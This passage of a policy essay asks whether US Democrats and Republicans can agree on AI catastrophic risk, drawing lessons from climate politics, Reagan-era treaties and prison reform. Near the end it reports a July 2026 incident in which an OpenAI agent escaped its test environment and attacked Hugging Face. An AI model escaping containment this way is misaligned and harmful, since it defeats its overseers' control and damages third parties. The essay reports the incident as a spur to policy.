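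Merkley and Stecula combined nearly 200 opinion polls with a computer analysis of news coverage, and found that changes in climate scepticism followed cues from party leaders, particularly Democratic ones. Events that affected both the news and public opinion could explain part of this, so the researchers also tested party cues in an experiment with 3,000 Americans. The experiment is better evidence that cues can cause scepticism, but it can't show how much of the historical change was caused by cues.

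Another study suggests that political leaders influenced doubts about climate change, but it does not settle which party mattered more. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that conservatives who followed the news were more likely to doubt global warming. Following the news made no difference to their doubts about evolution, which politicians seldom discuss.

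If Merkley and Stecula are right, Democrats who campaign on catastrophic AI risk could put Republicans off the idea even if no Republican leader attacks it. That hadn't visibly happened by 2026. Conservatives' concern about extinction had stayed level while liberals' rose, but Democrats had only just begun to make AI a priority.

Egan and Mullin also show that sorting can help a party act alone. In 2009 more than one in six House Democrats voted against their party's main climate bill. The bill passed the House only with some Republican votes and then died in the Senate. By 2022 Democrats were united enough to pass the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest American climate law so far, without any Republican votes. They used the budget procedure that needs only a simple majority.

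That law was large but not secure. In July 2025, Republicans passed a budget bill that ended many of its tax credits ahead of schedule. The Senate had voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from the same bill. Policy made by executive order had changed direction with each new president since Obama.

The comparison between climate and AI is weakest on economic interests. Many Republican voters work in oil, gas and coal or live near those industries, while the leading AI developers are mostly in Democratic California, and data centres are unpopular with voters of both parties. Rules for frontier models also apply directly to only a handful of companies, while cutting carbon emissions affects almost every household and business. Republicans therefore have less to lose from AI safety rules than they had from carbon limits. The main exception is the fear that such rules would make the United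 States fall behind China.

### Two agreements under Reagan

Ronald Reagan disliked regulation and distrusted the Soviet Union, but his administration signed two of the most successful agreements on global dangers within three months of each other.

From 1974, chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999, and the US Senate approved it 83–0.

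Reagan's officials had disagreed about a treaty to limit CFCs. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel reportedly preferred to encourage people to wear hats and sunglasses. Secretary of State George Shultz supported a treaty, and White House economists calculated that preventing skin cancers was worth far more than replacing CFCs would cost. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had come to accept international limits in 1986 and could expect to sell the substitutes.

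Governments signed the Montreal Protocol while researchers were still debating whether CFCs had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The first cuts were moderate, and governments tightened them to a complete phase-out as the evidence improved.

AI lacks several of these advantages. Satellites can measure ozone, but there is no method most experts accept for measuring the chance of losing control of a future AI system. CFCs also had replacements. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter, says controllable AI tools for particular problems could replace superintelligence. Such tools might be enough for a hospital that wants help with diagnosis, but not for a company or an army that wants one system able to do almost anything.

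In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty abolishing their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Senate approved it by 93 to 5. Jimmy Carter, a Democrat, had signed a treaty in 1979 that limited long-range weapons, but the full Senate never voted on it.

Reagan had attacked Carter's treaty as a candidate, so it was hard to call him soft on the Soviet Union, though a few conservatives tried. The activist Howard Phillips called him a "useful idiot" of Soviet propaganda, and four of the five senators who voted against Reagan's treaty were Republicans. But his reputation doesn't fully explain why his treaty fared better than Carter's. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan six months after Carter signed his, and Gorbachev later accepted inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had refused.

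Trump could play a similar role on AI. If a president who had called the danger a hoax asked for binding limits, Republicans could hardly dismiss him as a doomer. His voluntary accord on audits is already a small step in that direction.

AI would still be harder to control than missiles. Inspectors could count missiles, which belonged to governments and had no commercial use. An AI model is a file that people can copy, and the same chips can train a medical system or a cyberweapon. American and Soviet negotiators also knew what a nuclear warhead would do, so they did not have to settle whether the danger existed. Even this treaty eventually failed when the United States withdrew in 2019, after administrations of both parties had accused Russia of breaking it.

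### How conservatives changed their minds about prisons

American prison reform required a party to give up a position it had campaigned on for decades, which neither of Reagan's agreements had done. Republicans had long promised tougher sentences, and many Democrats had copied them. Starting around the late 1990s, a growing number of conservatives argued that the country imprisoned too many people.

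According to Washington Monthly's *How Do You Get Ideologues to Change Their Minds* (2016), the political scientists David Dagan and Steven Teles trace this change in their book *Prison Break* to some twenty years of relationship-building among Christian conservatives, leading Republicans, libertarian think tanks and funders. The important step was what Dan Kahan, who led the numeracy study on gun control, calls identity vouching, in which a respected member of a political group assures the others that they can hold a new position and still belong.

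Some of the people who vouched had unusual authority. Chuck Colson, an aide to President Nixon, went to prison over the Watergate scandal and then founded a Christian ministry for prisoners. Edwin Meese, Reagan's former attorney general, supported the Right on Crime campaign.

Conservatives who supported prison reform made what Reason, a libertarian magazine, describes as an "indigenous" conservative argument, rather than borrowing the left's case about racial injustice. They could call prisons an expensive government programme with poor results and say that sinners can be redeemed. Each side also had to accept things it disliked. Dagan and Teles advised liberals to tolerate electronic monitoring and paternalistic rehabilitation, and conservatives to pay much more for parole and other services.

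An experiment on climate change supports the idea that vouching works. In *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019) attributed messages to Republican leaders, Democratic leaders, military officials or climate scientists. Naming Republican or military leaders as the source could make a message more effective. An admiral or a Republican senator may therefore do more to persuade conservatives about AI than a computer scientist with better evidence.

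A month after Trump took office, Dagan and Teles discussed in Georgetown University's *Still Right on Crime* whether the conservative reformers could survive a law-and-order president. In December 2018 Trump signed the First Step Act, which shortened some federal sentences. The Senate had passed it 87–12, and all twelve opponents were Republicans.

The change did not last for everyone. Ron DeSantis voted for an early version of the act as a congressman. In 2023, while running for president after a rise in violent crime, he called it a "jailbreak bill" and promised to repeal it.

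The biggest problem with applying this comparison to AI is time. Prison reformers had about twenty years, and states such as Texas could try alternatives to prison and show other conservatives the results. Some AI researchers expect systems that could escape human control within a few years, and no state can demonstrate that it has prevented a catastrophe. But most Republicans have not spent decades campaigning against AI safety rules, so they have less to retract.

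### Agreement across party lines on AI

Some people who might vouch for concerns about AI risk have already signed a public statement. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The statement has since collected 71,390 signatures.

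Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the call for a superintelligence ban, but so did the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and formerly the country's top military officer. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* singles out Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and early Trump supporter, as a sign of concern on the religious right.

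Their reasons differed. Hardin (2026) reports in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* that the computer scientist Stuart Russell stressed the chance of human extinction, Moore called superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous, and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that grooms children and sells advertising. The statement covers all these reasons, listing concerns that range from unemployment and lost liberties to national security and extinction.

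That breadth shows that prominent conservatives can call for very strict limits without leaving their political community. But it is weak evidence of agreement on policy, because signing carries little risk and the statement doesn't specify who would judge the scientific consensus or enforce a ban in China. The political signatories named by the Future of Life Institute include seven former members of Congress from both parties. Former members don't face primaries, so their support shows little about what sitting members could do without risking their seats.

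The poll released with the statement found that 64% of Americans wanted either no superhuman AI or none until developers could show that it was safe and controllable. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but he seems to have reached this figure by subtracting the 5% who supported unregulated development. People who oppose unregulated development may still want American companies to win the race.

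Another broad coalition followed in March 2026, when Bannon, progressives, labour unions and religious groups agreed on 34 principles, including keeping humans in charge and preventing concentrations of power (Dawn, *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*, 2026). When Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders spoke at the same Washington event that September, both warned of catastrophe. But Sanders wanted Congress to pass a law, while Bannon preferred that Trump act alone because legislation would take too long (Shepard and Birnbaum, *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*, 2026). The next president could quickly undo anything Trump did alone.

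Sitting members of Congress have committed to less. The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus began in November 2026 with 29 members, including its three co-chairs. Eight of the 29 were Republicans. Smalley thought even seven Republicans was notable, given the White House's opposition to regulating AI. Three of the eight are from Utah, which has only four House seats and where Republican legislators have pursued their own AI rules.

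Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026) lists members who have recently disagreed about AI policy. Greg Casar wants to pause advanced AI, whereas Jay Obernolte wanted to suspend state AI laws. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna opposed California's SB 1047, and Lofgren had objected to its focus on hypothetical existential risks. Both have now joined a caucus formed partly to address loss of control, so opposing one bill on catastrophic risk evidently did not commit them to opposing all such efforts.

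The caucus will endorse bills, brief members and connect offices with outside experts. If Republicans attend, this would directly counter each party's tendency to hear only its own experts. But a caucus is voluntary and can't send a bill to the floor or force a company to testify.

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, has proposed something stronger, modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946. That committee drew members from both chambers and both parties, and it could send bills directly to the House and Senate. It also came to promote the nuclear industry it oversaw. Thomas Massie, a departing Republican congressman, already suspects Congress of a similar weakness on AI. In a reply to Amodei on X, reported by Newsweek, he wrote that he didn't think Congress would ever "bite the hand that feeds it".

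China can bring the parties together as well as push them towards faster development. On September 24, 2026, ten days after Trump's "hoax" posts, the Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), a group of House Democrats and Republicans, published a letter to Trump as he met President Xi Jinping. Its co-chairs and AI working group asked for more coordination with China on testing and on reporting incidents, and for clear consequences for AI-enabled attacks on American infrastructure. A member could support the letter because they feared AI, China or both.

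### Whether a shared policy needs a shared belief

People who disagree about a danger can still support the same precaution. Egan and Mullin point out that DeSantis has spent billions on flood protection in Florida while avoiding any mention of climate change. In March 2026 he also told state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute on protecting families from harmful AI companions. He could adopt both policies without accepting the usual case for preventing a global catastrophe.

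Whether legislators who disagree about AI risk can support the same measure depends mostly on what it costs. Suppose two legislators agree that an AI catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage and that either audits or a slowdown would cut the chance of one by a tenth. If one legislator puts that chance at 10% and the other at 0.5%, either measure is worth $100 billion to the first and $5 billion to the second. Both can support audits that cost $1 billion, but only the first should support a slowdown that costs $50 billion.

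The second legislator might still vote for the slowdown if she thought it would also protect $50 billion worth of jobs, bringing its total value to her to $55 billion. Left–right coalitions on AI can give legislators additional reasons of this kind, because unions raise concerns about jobs, churches about human dignity and generals about security.

Such coalitions are better at blocking laws than at writing them. The senators who voted 99–1 against a ban on state AI laws only had to agree to oppose it. Writing a new rule means choosing one regulator, one threshold and one set of penalties, and people who support a rule for different reasons will want different ones. Newsweek cites a poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, but "guardrails" can mean anything from a warning label to a ban.

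One solution is to put the parts that both parties accept in a separate bill. California did this when it passed the milder SB 53 after SB 1047 failed. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that House members of both parties tried it in July 2026, when they took the provisions on audits and transparency reports out of a larger package and introduced them on their own.

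Disagreement about the danger can affect how a law is enforced after it passes. Officials can easily apply a rule that companies must publish a safety plan, whatever they believe about the danger. But a rule against releasing models that pose an "unreasonable risk" requires someone to judge the risk, and that person usually answers to the president. An administration that thinks catastrophe is a hoax could leave such a law in place and never block a model. A law can pass with little agreement about catastrophe, but its strictest provisions will work only if officials take the danger seriously under both parties.

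### What an accident would do

Many people who work on AI safety expect a serious accident to end the argument over AI risk. If an AI system shut down hospitals in several states, for example, most sceptical legislators would know it had happened without having to trust effective altruists, think tanks, Anthropic or the other party.

The parties might still disagree about why it happened. One could blame the system's goals and ask for limits on frontier models, while the other blamed poor hospital security, a foreign enemy or an overregulated industry that had fallen behind. The facts that matter most for policy would come from experts and company records, so distrust of sources could return within days.

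The Covid-19 pandemic brought the parties together only briefly. In March 2020 the Senate passed a large relief package 96–0, but within months the parties were fighting over masks and closures, and later over vaccines. The Breakthrough Institute's *Learning to Speak Across the Climate Divide*, a reply to Merkley and Stecula, allows that an attack or a virus can produce some consensus "for a while at any rate".

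Events can also change what legislators talk about without bringing them closer to agreement. *Time to Wake Up* (2021), a study of congressional speeches about climate change from 1996 to 2015, found that the agenda followed news stories and outside events "both for better and for worse", so an embarrassing story about scientists can get as much attention as a hurricane.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment, is the closest thing to a test of whether a serious incident can bring the parties together. Republicans and Democrats in the new caucus both cited it as a reason to act, and it helped lead to bipartisan bills on AI agents. Trump still dismissed the larger danger two months later. The test was limited, however, because nobody died and a break-in at a technology company is easy to treat as ordinary hacking.

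A worse accident would be more likely to unite the parties if it hurt people in both parties' states and investigators could quickly establish the cause. If a Chinese model caused the accident, Republicans and Democrats could easily agree to restrict Chinese AI, but that would do nothing about the same fault in an American model. The first explanations of an accident with an American model would probably come from the company's political allies and opponents.

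Speed would matter too, because the period of unity might last only weeks. Congress could act in that time if members had already negotiated a bill, as the senators behind the stalled safety talks were trying to do. The House caucus also plans to have developers, technical experts and officials brief members after any significant incident. If the briefings took place within a day or two, Republicans and Democrats would hear the same account of the incident before their leaders told them whom to blame.
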